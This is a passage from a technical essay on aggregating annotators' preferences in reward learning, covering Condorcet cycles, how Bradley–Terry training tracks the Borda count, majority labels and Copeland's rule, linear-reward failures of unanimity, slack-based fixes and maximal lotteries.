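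The cycles in the theorem also come from sampling a limited panel rather than from the population itself. In a Luce model with weights $\lambda_y$, a random annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\lambda_y/(\lambda_y+\lambda_{y'})$, which is the Bradley–Terry formula with $r(y)=\ln\lambda_y$. Majorities in the whole population therefore rank the responses by weight and never form a cycle. But a long list contains many responses with similar weights, and a small panel's majority will differ from the population's on some of these close pairs.

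Suppose one response has a weight of 1.5 and 999 others have a weight of 1. In the population, the first response beats every other by 60 to 40. If the number of annotators is fixed, the chance that the panel has a Condorcet winner still goes to zero as more rivals with a weight of 1 are added. But by Hoeffding's inequality, a panel of about 500 who ranked all 1,000 responses would show the first response beating every rival at least 95% of the time. For a developer who uses annotators to learn about a larger public, the theorem therefore matters mainly when the panel is small. It matters more if the panel is itself the electorate, because cycles in the panel's majorities are then real and not sampling error.

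### Why a cycle may leave a response unbeaten

Liu and colleagues also prove that, when there are no ties, a reward function can agree with every majority exactly when there is no cycle. A response can still be popular when there is a cycle among the others. In the table of four responses above, $y_1$ beats $y_2$, $y_2$ beats $y_3$, and $y_3$ beats $y_1$, so no reward function can reproduce all six majorities. But $y_4$ beats the other three, so a developer who wants the popular response can choose it.

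A Condorcet winner can be much more likely than the absence of any cycle. The web page *Condorcet cycles* gives formulas for both probabilities if a fair coin decided every majority. With $m$ options, the chance of no cycle would be $m!/2^{m(m-1)/2}$, and the chance of a Condorcet winner would be $m/2^{m-1}$. For four options these are 37.5% and 50%. For ten, they are about one in ten million and 2%.

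Coin flips are a poor model of voting because they don't reflect each voter's consistent ranking. Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari collect formulas for the chance of a Condorcet winner when many voters draw their rankings at random, with every ranking equally likely.

| Number of responses | Chance of a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|
| 3 | 91% |
| 4 | 82% |
| 5 | 75% |
| 6 | 68% |

For the short lists that annotators usually see, then, a winner is likely even when their rankings follow no pattern at all.

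Longer lists make a winner less likely, but only gradually. *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (Sauermann, 2022) gives the exact rate for any fixed odd number of voters with random rankings. For three voters and $m$ responses, the chance is close to $2.78/\sqrt{m}$. At 300 responses it is still about 16%, although the chance of some cycle is above 99.6%. With $2k-1$ voters the chance falls in proportion to $m^{-(k-1)/k}$, so it falls faster for larger panels. Liu and colleagues show that the same rates hold, apart from logarithmic factors, for Luce models whose weights stay within fixed limits, and that the chance still goes to zero as the list grows if a minority of the annotators, not too close to half, have arbitrary rankings.

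Sauermann proves that a winner is least likely when voters choose with equal probability among the $m$ rankings that run through the options in the same circular order from different starting points. With three voters and three options, the chance of a winner is then 77.8%, compared with 94.4% when all rankings are equally likely. Adding voters lowers the chance further, to 63% with five voters and toward zero as the panel grows, because the population itself now has a cycle. If a population's opinions are cyclic, collecting more labels will therefore not produce an unbeaten response.

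Sauermann expects real choices to have an unbeaten option much more often than random ones, because some options are clearly better than others. Preferences may also line up along one dimension. Suppose annotators disagree only about length, and each prefers whichever response is closer to her ideal length on a suitable scale. Then no response can beat the favourite of the annotator with the median ideal length, because she and everyone on one side of her prefer it to any given rival. Few prompts are likely to be this simple, because responses also differ in tone, accuracy and politics.

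### How often cycles occur in practice

Condorcet winners are common in real votes. The University of Chicago's Center for Effective Government concludes that virtually all real-world elections have one, and notes that voters in partisan elections largely line up on a left–right spectrum. Andrew Myers, who runs an online voting service, found one in 83% of its nonpolitical polls with at least 10 votes and in 98.8% of those with at least 300, according to Electowiki's *Condorcet winner criterion*.

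We would expect this difference if many apparent failures came from having too few voters. It isn't conclusive, because larger polls may also differ in subject or number of options. Still, it suggests that a developer who finds no unbeaten response with ten annotators should collect more labels before concluding that the preferences form a true cycle.

These polls are only indirect evidence about language models. Their options were mostly distinct proposals that somebody thought worth making, whereas a model can generate dozens of nearly equivalent answers to one prompt. Nearly equivalent answers produce close votes, and small panels create spurious cycles when votes are close. Measuring the rate for model responses directly would require panels of a few hundred people, with everyone on a panel ranking the same responses, over many prompts.

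### Cycles inside a reward model

Dong and colleagues come closer to reward learning, though they measure how badly one score fits people's comparisons rather than how often cycles occur. Their split of a reward model's excess loss depends on its embedding $\phi$, the numerical representation from which it computes each score. Write $p$ for the true share of annotators who prefer $y$ to $y'$, and $q_r$ for the share that the reward model predicts. Let $p_\phi$ be the average of $p$ over all pairs that the embedding cannot tell apart. The reward model's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by

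$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_\phi)\big]}_{\text{embedding loss}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\phi\,\|\,q_r)\big]}_{\text{agreement cost}},$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two predictions of a yes-or-no choice. The first term is the loss from merging distinct responses, and the second is the loss from fitting a single score. The split is exact because $p_\phi$ and $q_r$ are constant within each group of merged pairs, so only the average of $p$ in the group matters to the second term.

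In the three-response cycle, each majority is two to one. The Bradley–Terry formula could match these shares only if each response scored $\ln 2$ higher than the next. The three leads would then add up to $3\ln 2$, or about 2.08. But score differences around any loop must add up to zero, so no reward fits these shares.

An embedding that separates all three responses does best when it gives them equal scores. Its embedding loss is then zero, and its agreement cost is about 0.038 if we draw both responses of each pair at random from the three. Merging $y_1$ with $y_3$ turns the cycle into a tie, which lowers the agreement cost to zero but raises the embedding loss to 0.038, so the total is the same.

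Dong and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the agreement cost from how often random triples form cycles. Triples without lopsided votes get extra weight. In the example, the bound is about 0.012, a third of the actual value. They show that more detailed embeddings reduce a lower bound on the embedding loss and, under mild assumptions, raise a lower bound on the agreement cost.

Their experiments used made-up preferences and three real datasets: joke ratings from Jester (converted to pairwise preferences), rankings from Sushi, and human judgements of chatbot dialogues from MT-Bench. The same trade-off between the two losses appeared with direct preference optimization, a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

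The total loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. If a finer embedding keeps all the distinctions of a coarser one, a reward model using the finer embedding can still make exactly the same predictions, so added detail cannot raise the lowest achievable total loss. The higher loss at finer levels must therefore have another cause, such as incomplete fitting or finer embeddings that lose some of the coarser ones' distinctions.

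Training the embedding and the reward together does not solve the problem either. In simulations on made-up preferences, Dong and colleagues alternated for ten rounds between fitting the reward and shifting the responses towards higher scores, and the total excess loss rose. They prove that this process can settle only when the reward gives the same score to every response still in use.

A positive agreement cost does not prove that there is a cycle either. Suppose $y_1$ beats $y_2$, $y_2$ beats $y_3$, and $y_1$ beats $y_3$, each by 60 to 40. There is no cycle, and $y_1$ is the Condorcet winner. But the Bradley–Terry formula adds the log-odds of the first two results, so it would require $y_1$ to beat $y_3$ by about 69 to 31. The agreement cost is therefore positive. The agreement costs that rose with finer embeddings on Jester, Sushi and MT-Bench could reflect many cycles, a few cycles or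 only mismatches of this kind. The raw margins would distinguish these cases and, if there are cycles, show whether some response is still unbeaten.

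## Fitting a reward model that ranks the unbeaten response first

Even when annotators' comparisons show that one response to a prompt beats every other, the developer still has to train a reward model, because the policy learns from scores, not votes. Ordinary Bradley–Terry training can give the top score to a different response, for two reasons. The loss depends on how large each win is as well as which response won. A real reward model also computes every score from the same parameters, so it cannot change one score without changing others.

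### Free scores follow the Borda count

To look at the loss alone, let training choose the score of each of $m$ responses freely, and let annotators compare every pair equally often. With plenty of data, and with the prompt left out of the notation, training minimises

$$L(r)=-\sum_{y\ne y'}P(y\succ y')\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big).$$

Raising $r(y)$ slightly changes this loss at the rate

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(y)}=\sum_{y'\ne y}\Big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)-P(y\succ y')\Big].$$

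Every such rate is zero at a minimum of the loss, so the model's predicted win shares for $y$ against its rivals must add up to the same total as $y$'s actual win shares. Dividing the actual total by $m-1$ gives the Borda score of $y$.

It remains to show that a higher Borda score means a higher reward. Add $\sigma(0)=\tfrac12$ to both sides, as if $y$ had also tied with itself:

$$\sum_{\text{all }z}\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)=\tfrac12+(m-1)\,\text{Borda}(y).$$

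The left side is now the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every response, because the sum always runs over the same list of scores. So ranking the responses by fitted reward gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying identity to Zermelo, and *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) restated the result for RLHF with annotators who differ in ways the data do not record.

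A response can beat every other response by majority vote and still not rank first by Borda score. Suppose three annotators rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and two others rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by three votes to two, so it is the Condorcet winner. Its Borda score, the average of its vote shares against B and C, is 0.6. B wins 40% of the votes against A and all of them against C, so it scores 0.7 and ranks first. C scores 0.2.

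Solving the equations with A's reward fixed at 0 gives B about 0.31 and C about −1.24. The fitted rewards imply the following shares.

| Pair | Annotators who prefer the first | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The model ranks B above A, although more annotators prefer A to B. More data would not fix this, because the model was fitted to the exact vote shares. If the original policy gave the three responses equal probability, the trained policy produces B 51% of the time and A 38% of the time with $\beta=1$. With $\beta=10$, it produces B about 95% of the time.

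C causes the reversal. If annotators had compared only A and B, A would lead by 0.41, as in any 60–40 split. Halpern and colleagues state the theorem for pairs in which a developer draws both responses from some distribution. In this example, A comes first if C makes up less than a fifth of the draws, and B comes first if it makes up more. A developer can therefore change the winner by sampling a few more poor answers, or near-copies of one poor answer, even if no annotator's opinion changes.

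If every pair is equally common, Bradley–Terry training with free scores may not rank a Condorcet winner first, but it never ranks it last. A Condorcet winner takes more than half the votes against each rival, so its Borda score is above the average of one half. A developer could therefore find the winner by discarding every response with a below-average score, refitting on those that remain, and repeating. In the example, this removes C in the first round, and A then beats B. Nanson's method, a nineteenth-century voting rule, works the same way and always keeps a Condorcet winner.

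### Majority labels and Copeland's rule

A simpler change is to replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, prove that the argument above holds for any weights on the two sides of a pair, as long as the two weights have the same sum for every pair. The fitted scores then rank responses by the total weight each one receives. If the majority's side gets weight 1 and the other side gets 0, that total is the number of majority contests a response wins, which is the number Copeland's rule ranks by. In the example, A wins two contests, B one and C none, so the order is now A, B, C.

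Copeland's rule always ranks a Condorcet winner first, because that response wins all $m-1$ of its contests and every other response loses at least one. The rule also satisfies pairwise majority consistency, a stronger condition that requires the learned reward to reproduce the majority ranking whenever the majorities form a complete one. Xiao and colleagues show that training on majority labels satisfies both conditions when annotators have ranked all the responses, and that it also respects unanimous preferences.

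These proofs assume that the loss has a minimum, but with majority labels it often has none. The labels set A's share of wins to 1, and no finite lead in score makes the predicted share exactly 1. Training can always lower the loss by raising A's score, so the score grows without limit. A stays in front, but when the policy is trained, the reward overwhelms the penalty for drifting from the original model. *Differential Voting* (2026), which proposes a smoothed version of Copeland's rule as a loss, adds a regularisation term for the same reason.

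An ordinary penalty on large scores is enough here. Add $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y r(y)^2$ to the loss. The condition for a minimum becomes

$$\text{wins}(y)=\sum_{y'\ne y}\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)+\lambda\,r(y).$$

Adding one half to both sides again makes the right side the same increasing function of its score for every response, so the order is still Copeland's. All the scores are now finite. With $\lambda=0.1$, A gets about 1.76, B gets 0 and C gets about −1.76.

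Training on majority labels discards the size of each majority. A would get a reward of 1.76 whether it won both its contests by 51 to 49 or unanimously. With $\beta=1$ and an original policy that gives the three responses equal probability, the new policy gives A 83% of the time in either case. A small panel's majority may also be the result of sampling error, but it gets the same label as a unanimous vote.

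Ties need separate handling because a popular response only has to avoid losing. Suppose there are five responses, where $y_1$ ties with all the others, $y_2$ beats $y_3$ and $y_4$, $y_3$ beats $y_4$ and $y_5$, $y_4$ beats $y_5$, and $y_5$ beats $y_2$. Only $y_1$ is unbeaten. If a tie counts as half a win, $y_1$ has 2 wins, while $y_2$ and $y_3$ have 2.5 each, so Copeland's rule ranks two beaten responses above the only popular one. A developer who has already tested for popularity can avoid this by labelling each of $y_1$'s ties as a win for $y_1$, which gives it four wins.

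### When standard training already does this

Xiao and colleagues begin from a puzzle. If standard training follows the Borda count, which can miss a Condorcet winner, why do the resulting models work so well? They answer that developers usually pay for only one label per pair. Their theorem needs three conditions:

- training can choose each response's score freely
- every pair of responses to the prompt has a label
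- exactly one annotator labelled each pair, though different pairs may have different annotators.

The recorded share for each pair is then 0 or 1, so standard training and training on majority labels are the same. If the recorded labels contain a Condorcet winner, it gets the highest score, and if they form a complete ranking, the scores reproduce it.

The theorem is correct, but its majority for each pair is a single annotator's label. In the example with five annotators, suppose a developer picks one of them at random for each pair. A wins both of its comparisons with probability $0.6\times0.6$, or 36%. B wins both with probability 40%, because it beats A 40% of the time and never loses to C. In the remaining 24% of cases the labels form a cycle. So the recorded labels make B the Condorcet winner slightly more often than A, although A is the Condorcet winner among the annotators. If one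 random annotator ranks all three responses instead, A comes first 60% of the time and B 40%, and the reward model learns that person's ranking.

Response A does worse when the reward model generalises across prompts. Suppose thousands of prompts share the same pattern of opinion, and each has one label per pair. If the model treats these prompts alike, it fits the average of their labels. The averages are 60%, 60% and 100%, as in the table above, and the fitted scores put B first again. Single labels therefore restore Condorcet consistency only to the extent that the model memorises individual labels. Xiao and colleagues call the benefit "largely incidental" and recommend majority labels, which require far more annotation, to developers who can afford several annotators per pair.

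### Scores that share parameters

Reward models have to score responses that nobody has compared, so they cannot choose each score freely. Ge and colleagues study the simplest case. Each response has a known list of features $\phi(y)$, and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

$$r_\theta(y)=\langle\theta,\phi(y)\rangle=\theta_1\phi_1(y)+\dots+\theta_d\phi_d(y).$$

The reward model keeps a pretrained language model's internal representation fixed and trains only the weights $\theta$ of one last layer on top of it.

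Shared weights can make a reward model violate even unanimity, which requires that if every annotator prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher score. For example, suppose four responses differ in length and in the number of correct facts.

| Response | Words | Correct facts | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 295 | 26 | 0.87 |
| $y_2$ | 300 | 25 | 0.89 |
| $y_3$ | 200 | 25 | 0.47 |
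| $y_4$ | 100 | 5 | 0 |

Two of the three annotators like both length and facts, and value one fact as much as ten words. They rank the responses in the order shown in the table. The third wants the shortest answer and ranks them $y_4$, $y_3$, $y_1$, $y_2$. All three prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, and $y_1$ beats $y_3$ and $y_4$ by two votes to one each. The Borda count also puts $y_1$ first.

A linear reward fitted to all these votes with the Bradley–Terry loss ranks $y_2$ first. It adds about 0.0042 for each word and 0.0025 for each fact, so a fact raises the reward about as much as 0.6 of a word. $y_1$ has one more fact than $y_2$ but five fewer words, so it scores lower. No annotator agrees with this trade-off, because two of them value facts far more highly and the third prefers the shorter text.

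The first two annotators' own weights would be better, since they rank all four responses as the majorities do. Training doesn't produce them because the two weights must fit six comparisons at once, five of which involve large differences on which annotators disagree. The fitted weights mostly reflect the best compromise on those five. Correcting the order of $y_1$ and $y_2$ would hardly lower the loss, because the two responses are so similar that any moderate weights give them nearly equal scores.

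Ge and colleagues prove that the problem extends beyond the logistic formula. For any convex loss that never falls as the model's error grows and can fall below its value at a tie, they construct responses and annotators for which the best linear reward violates both unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. The hinge loss, another common choice, meets these conditions. Strictly convex losses fail too, whether or not they meet them. The result holds even when every annotator has ranked every response and a linear reward fits each annotator's own ranking, so neither missing data nor unusual tastes can explain it.

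Their construction uses six responses, three of which are near-copies of the other three. Nasipuri and colleagues, whose method appears below, point out that the printed proof contains a wrong weight vector, but the theorem still holds once the vector is corrected.

### Richer models and more balanced data

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that making the reward model more flexible does not remove these failures if the amount of flexibility is fixed in advance. For polynomial rewards of any given degree, the paper constructs a case with only two features and three annotators in which the best fit violates both unanimity and pairwise majority consistency.

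The construction starts with two responses at the same point. Hollender and Kraiczy surround them with enough other responses that only one polynomial of the permitted degree minimises the loss, and they arrange for this polynomial to decrease in a direction that every annotator likes. They then move one of the two responses a tiny distance in that direction, so every annotator prefers it to the other. Because the move is so small, the loss-minimising polynomial barely changes. It still decreases in that direction, so it gives the preferred response the lower score.

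They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer, a fixed number of units and a limit on the size of the parameters, though only for unanimity. They conjecture that it extends to deeper networks and to transformers. The constructions use 8 responses for a polynomial of degree 2 and 112 for one of degree 10. For a network with two hidden units they use 27, and by the same formula a network with a hundred units would need about 1.5 million. A large network trained on a few responses per prompt is therefore closer to a model that can set each response's score freely, at least for the responses in its training data. The theorems show that such a model is not guaranteed to satisfy unanimity, but they leave open how often training actually violates it.

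Hollender and Kraiczy also give the clearest explanation of why the failures happen. Disagreement between annotators limits how large the weights can get, because a large weight makes the model confidently wrong about every annotator who prefers the response it ranks lower. Within that limit, training sets the weights mainly to fit comparisons that are common or that involve large differences in features. They show that an explicit limit on the length of the weight vector can have the same effect even with a single annotator and no disagreement. Developers often impose a similar limit through weight decay, which penalises large parameters.

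If uneven comparisons cause the problem, a developer might change the comparisons instead of the model. For linear rewards, Hollender and Kraiczy describe each comparison by the difference between the two responses' features, which has a direction and a length. They prove that training respects unanimity if the differences cover all directions uniformly, all have the same length, and at least two annotators have different tastes. The guarantee extends to pairs that nobody has compared.

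The proof uses the symmetry of uniform data, which makes each annotator's contribution to the loss depend only on the length of the fitted weight vector and its angle to the annotator's own. If the fitted weights reversed a unanimous preference, tilting them towards the direction everyone prefers, without changing their length, would reduce their angle to every annotator's weights. Each annotator's loss would fall, so the original weights could not have minimized the total loss.

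Hollender and Kraiczy show that training can still violate unanimity when the directions are uniform but the lengths vary. Developers can equalise the lengths by rescaling each difference before computing the loss. In the example with four responses, if the units are a hundred words and twenty facts, rescaling puts $y_1$ first. It also places $y_3$ slightly above $y_2$, although two of the three annotators prefer $y_2$. The choice of units also affects the result, because it determines which differences count as long.

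Hollender and Kraiczy also prove that uniform data do not guarantee pairwise majority consistency. Suppose 60% of annotators share one weight vector and 40% share another. The majority agrees with the first group on every pair, so majority consistency requires the reward to rank all responses as that group does. Training instead produces a compromise between the two groups. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that majority consistency is desirable here, since the output would jump from one group's ranking to the other's as the split passed 50%. Popularity has the same property, so their objection applies to majority rule itself.

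### Building the ranking position by position

Majority labels also help with linear rewards, but less than with free scores. Ge and colleagues prove that training on these labels restores pairwise majority consistency whenever some linear reward reproduces the majorities. In the example, a linear reward reproduces all six majorities, so scaling up its weights brings the loss on majority labels arbitrarily close to zero, and the reward ranks $y_1$ first.

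Unanimity can still fail when the majorities form a ranking that no linear reward can reproduce. Any linear reward must then reverse at least one majority. A rule that uses only the winner of each contest cannot distinguish a unanimous win from a narrow one, so it may reverse the unanimous win. Ge and colleagues prove that every linear rule based only on the directions of the majorities can fail this way, whatever loss it uses.

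Their own repair, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, gives the rule the missing information. Pareto optimality is another name for unanimity. The rule works as follows:

1. Count each response's majority wins, and list every pair on which all annotators agree.
2. Take the response with the most wins and check whether some weights rank it first while respecting every unanimous pair. If none do, try the response with the next most wins, and so on.
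3. Fix the first response that passes in first place, and fill second place in the same way, now also requiring that the weights keep the first place as it is.
4. Continue until every place is filled.

Each check is a linear program, a set of linear inequalities that a computer can solve in polynomial time. The rule needs at most on the order of $m^2$ checks for $m$ responses. Ge and colleagues prove that the rule satisfies unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. They also prove that it ranks a response first if most annotators do, and that a winning response stays first if an annotator moves it up. The rule needs only the unanimous pairs and the direction of each majority, so a developer does not have to collect full rankings.

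This list does not include Condorcet consistency, and no linear rule can satisfy it. Suppose three annotators each have a different favourite, and all three rank a fourth response second. This compromise beats each favourite by two votes to one. If its features are the average of the other three responses' features, every linear reward gives it the average of their scores. It can therefore never come first, even though each annotator's own ranking fits a linear reward. If each response's score could be set independently of its features, ordinary Bradley–Terry training would put the compromise first, since it has the highest Borda score.

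Ideally, majority voting would find such compromises. The same difficulty arises when annotators disagree only about length and the median annotator's ideal is unbeaten, because a reward that is linear in length can put only the longest or the shortest response first. Adding a feature such as squared length would solve that case. More detailed representations help in general, but Dong and colleagues found that they also make it harder to fit one score to conflicting comparisons.

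### Adding slack to each response

Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, loosen the linear model instead of searching within it. They give each response its own correction $\varepsilon_y$, which they call slack:

$$r(y)=\langle\theta,\phi(y)\rangle+\varepsilon_y.$$

With enough slack, the reward can reproduce any ranking, so the aim is to use as little as possible. Their main program minimises $\sum_y|\varepsilon_y|$ while requiring

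$$\langle\theta,\phi(y)-\phi(y')\rangle+\varepsilon_y-\varepsilon_{y'}\ge\eta$$

for each pair in which a majority prefers $y$ to $y'$. The margin $\eta$ is a small positive number that rules out ties. Every weight must lie between −1 and 1, since otherwise the program could meet the margin by making the weights enormous. If the program needs no slack, an ordinary linear reward already satisfies all the constraints. If it needs some, either no linear reward would do or the developer has set the margin too high.

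The constraints contradict each other when majorities form a cycle, so the program has to drop some of them. Nasipuri and colleagues drop only some of the majority constraints. They first considered dropping all of them and keeping only the unanimous ones, but a single cycle among poor responses could then keep a Condorcet winner from ranking first. Instead, they sort the responses by number of defeats, fewest first, and ignore any majority win of a later response over an earlier one. The remaining wins all run in the same direction along the list, so they cannot form a cycle. Finding the smallest set of wins to drop is hard in general, but sorting is fast and drops at most about five times as many as necessary.

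Sorting in this way preserves the most important comparisons. A Condorcet winner has no defeats, so it heads the list and keeps all its wins. A unanimous preference also survives. If everyone prefers $y$ to $y'$, then any response that beats $y$ also beats $y'$, and $y'$ loses to $y$ as well, so $y$ has fewer defeats and comes earlier. The reward with slack therefore satisfies unanimity, pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency for any features and any annotators. It handles the compromise response by giving it a little slack. Unlike the rule of Ge and colleagues, it does not need annotators whose own rankings fit a linear reward.

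The sorting doesn't take the width of a win into account when dropping one from a cycle. In the earlier table of four responses where $y_4$ beats the other three, each of those three has two defeats, so their order is arbitrary. That order determines whether the program ignores $y_3$'s win over $y_1$, the widest in the cycle, or a narrower one.

### What remains when the slack is gone

Slack is assigned to individual responses, so when the policy generates text that no annotator has seen, only the linear part of the reward can score it. Minimising slack does not make that part accurate. In an example from Nasipuri and colleagues with one annotator, one feature and four responses, minimising slack gives a weight that puts four of the six pairs in the wrong order, whereas a weight of the opposite sign would get only two wrong.

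Their final program adds a second term to the objective:

$$\sum_y|\varepsilon_y|+\lambda\sum_{(y,y')}\max\big(0,\;\eta-\langle\theta,\phi(y)-\phi(y')\rangle\big).$$

The second sum covers the pairs that the program has kept and penalizes the linear part whenever it fails to rank a pair correctly by the margin $\eta$. Raising $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on the linear part but increases the slack. An exact version would count the pairs in the wrong order, but that requires integer variables and becomes too slow, so Nasipuri and colleagues penalize the size of each shortfall instead.

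They tested the method on Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine Deliberation dataset. It contains 2,710 elections in which five people ranked four statements that a language model had written about a political question. They sampled 500 questions with 2,000 statements from these, and used a standard text-embedding model to turn each question and statement into 768 features. They then dropped the slack and counted how many of the kept pairs the linear reward put in the wrong order.

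| Method | All pairs | Unanimous pairs | Other majority pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least slack only | 1.59% | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| Slack plus penalty on the linear part | 1.39% | 0.44% | 1.72% |
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 17.51% | 2.24% | 22.71% |

Nasipuri and colleagues report a 16.12% reduction in errors compared with Bradley–Terry, meaning percentage points. The error rate fell from 17.51% to 1.39%, so their method made about 92% fewer errors.

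The comparison favours their method in two ways. First, the method trains on the majority's choice for the same pairs that the test counts, while Bradley–Terry training fits all the votes, including the minority's. Second, the test uses the same questions as the training. The four statements for each question have only three independent score differences, so 768 features are generally enough to fit any rankings on 256 questions, even random ones. With 500 questions, the program could still memorise a great deal.

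Results with fewer features fit this explanation. When Nasipuri and colleagues kept the number of questions the same but compressed the features from 768 to 500, their method's error rate rose from 1.39% to 13.31%. Bradley–Terry's error rate with 500 features was 20.50%. With 150 features, the error rates were 23.48% for their method and 25.71% for Bradley–Terry. Bradley–Terry reversed fewer unanimous pairs than their method in five of the eight runs with compressed features. With 500 features, for example, it reversed 3.34% of them, while their method reversed 5.07%.

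That last result is not surprising, because the program decides which pairs to keep from the directions of the majorities alone and gives a unanimous pair no more weight than one that split three to two. Once the slack is gone, the program is a linear rule that depends only on which response won each pair, and Ge and colleagues proved that every such rule violates unanimity for some set of annotators. An obvious change to try would be a larger penalty for unanimous pairs in the second sum.

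The more useful test for popularity would count how often the linear reward ranks the Condorcet winner first on new questions. Nasipuri and colleagues do not report that count. The test would also need more than five people per panel, because a majority of a five-person panel picks the wrong side of a 60–40 split about 32% of the time.

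## Choosing when every response is beaten by another

Some prompts have no popular response, no matter how many labels a developer collects. Suppose the electorate is ten annotators, who rank three responses. Four rank them A, B, C from best to worst; three rank them B, C, A; two rank them C, A, B; and one ranks them C, B, A. A beats B with 60% of the votes, B beats C with 70%, and C beats A with 60%.

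The model still has to answer. Standard Bradley–Terry training would rank the responses by Borda score, which is 0.55 for B, 0.5 for A and 0.45 for C, so the policy would favour B even though six of the ten annotators prefer A to B. A developer who wants to stay closer to majority voting can choose the least beaten response or the one with the most wins, or have the model pick at random with carefully set probabilities.

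### The least beaten response and the one with most wins

The maximin rule picks the response whose worst defeat is narrowest. In the example, A and B each get 40% of the votes in their worst contest and C gets 30%, so A and B tie. Copeland's rule counts majority wins. Each response has one win, so all three tie, as they do in any cycle of three. In the earlier example with 23 voters, Copeland's rule again gives a tie, while maximin picks B, which lost by only 11 votes to 12.

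Unless there is a tie, both rules select a single response, so the developer can keep the usual reward model. If training can set each response's score freely, the developer can rank the chosen response first by labelling it the winner of every comparison that includes it.

Maximin can, however, pick a response that loses to every other response. Suppose A, B and C form a cycle in which each wins by 60 to 40, and 45% of annotators rank a fourth response D first while the other 55% rank it last. D loses to each of the others by 45 to 55, but A, B and C each have a worse defeat of 40 to 60, so maximin picks D. Copeland's rule puts D last because D has no wins, but the rule ignores the size of wins and defeats.

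### The maximal lottery

A model can also draw its response at random. A maximal lottery for a prompt $x$ is a probability distribution $p$ over the candidate responses that satisfies

$$\sum_{y,y'}p(y)\,q(y')\,M_x(y,y')\ge 0$$

for every rival distribution $q$. As in the earlier test for popular policies, it is enough to check single responses as rivals. In the example, the maximal lottery gives A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. The table multiplies each margin by the probability of the response that earns it.

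| Rival | From drawing A | From drawing B | From drawing C | Expected margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.05 | +0.05 | 0 |
| B | +0.10 | 0 | −0.10 | 0 |
| C | −0.10 | +0.10 | 0 | 0 |

In a cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. A gets half because B beats C by a wide margin. With the 23 voters, the lottery gives B a probability of 7/11, A 3/11 and C 1/11. In the example with D, it gives A, B and C a third each and never draws D.

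A maximal lottery always exists. To see why, imagine a game in which two players each choose a distribution over responses, and the second pays the first the expected margin. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, the most that the first player can guarantee herself equals the least to which the second can hold her:

$$\max_p\min_q\, p^{\top}M_xq=\min_q\max_p\, p^{\top}M_xq=v.$$

The two players have the same choices, and swapping the players reverses the sign of every margin. The second player can guarantee whatever the first can, so $v=-v$ and $v=0$. Some distribution therefore has an expected margin of at least zero against every rival.

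A computer can find this distribution with a linear program:

$$\text{maximise } v \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_y p(y)M_x(y,y')\ge v \ \text{ for every } y',\qquad \sum_y p(y)=1,\qquad p(y)\ge 0.$$

The best value of $v$ is always zero, and the program takes polynomial time in the number of responses.

If a single response is popular, always giving it is a maximal lottery, and if that response is the Condorcet winner, no other lottery is maximal. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the lottery mixes responses only if there is no Condorcet winner, and then mixes at least three. These all belong to the smallest group whose members beat every response outside it, though the lottery may leave out some of that group. In one of their examples, four responses form a ring, and the lottery draws three of them with probability one third each and never draws the fourth.

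This group can be large, which partly addresses the worry that no single text could beat every other text a model might write. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* gives the example of a request to summarise the French Revolution. Many good summaries might each beat everything outside their group, and any of them would be an acceptable answer.

If 60% of annotators prefer one of two responses, a maximal lottery always picks that one, rather than picking each response in proportion to its support. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes population-proportional alignment as an alternative to both Borda-style training and maximal lotteries.

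### Popular mixed matchings

The literature on matchings has the same two fallbacks. According to Brandt and colleagues, McCutchen's least unpopular assignment corresponds to maximin, and the mixed popular assignment of Kavitha and colleagues corresponds to a maximal lottery. A mixed matching is a probability distribution over matchings, and it is popular if no matching beats it in expected votes.

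In the example where three agents all rank house $a$ first, $b$ second and $c$ third, no assignment is popular, but a mixed one is. It picks $(a,b,c)$, $(c,a,b)$ or $(b,c,a)$ with probability one third each, so each agent gets each house a third of the time. Under any fixed rival assignment, one agent gets $a$, and that agent prefers the rival two times in three and is otherwise indifferent. The agent who gets $c$ prefers the mixed assignment two times in three and is otherwise indifferent. The agent who gets $b$ is equally likely to prefer either assignment. The expected votes cancel, so no rival wins.

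Popularity has a weaker meaning here. The procedure cannot lose if the agents vote before the draw, but two agents will still want to change whichever of the three assignments is drawn.

Under this weaker meaning, a policy that answers many prompts independently can still be popular. In the earlier example, where one prompt in a thousand has a cycle, the policy can give the unbeaten response at the other 999 prompts and draw from the maximal lottery at the prompt with the cycle. Its expected margin against any other policy is then at least zero at every prompt, so no policy can beat it in expected votes.

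### The axiomatic case

Many rules randomise over a cycle, so a developer needs a reason to prefer these probabilities. In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, Brandl and Brandt (2026) derive them from two conditions on how a rule should behave.

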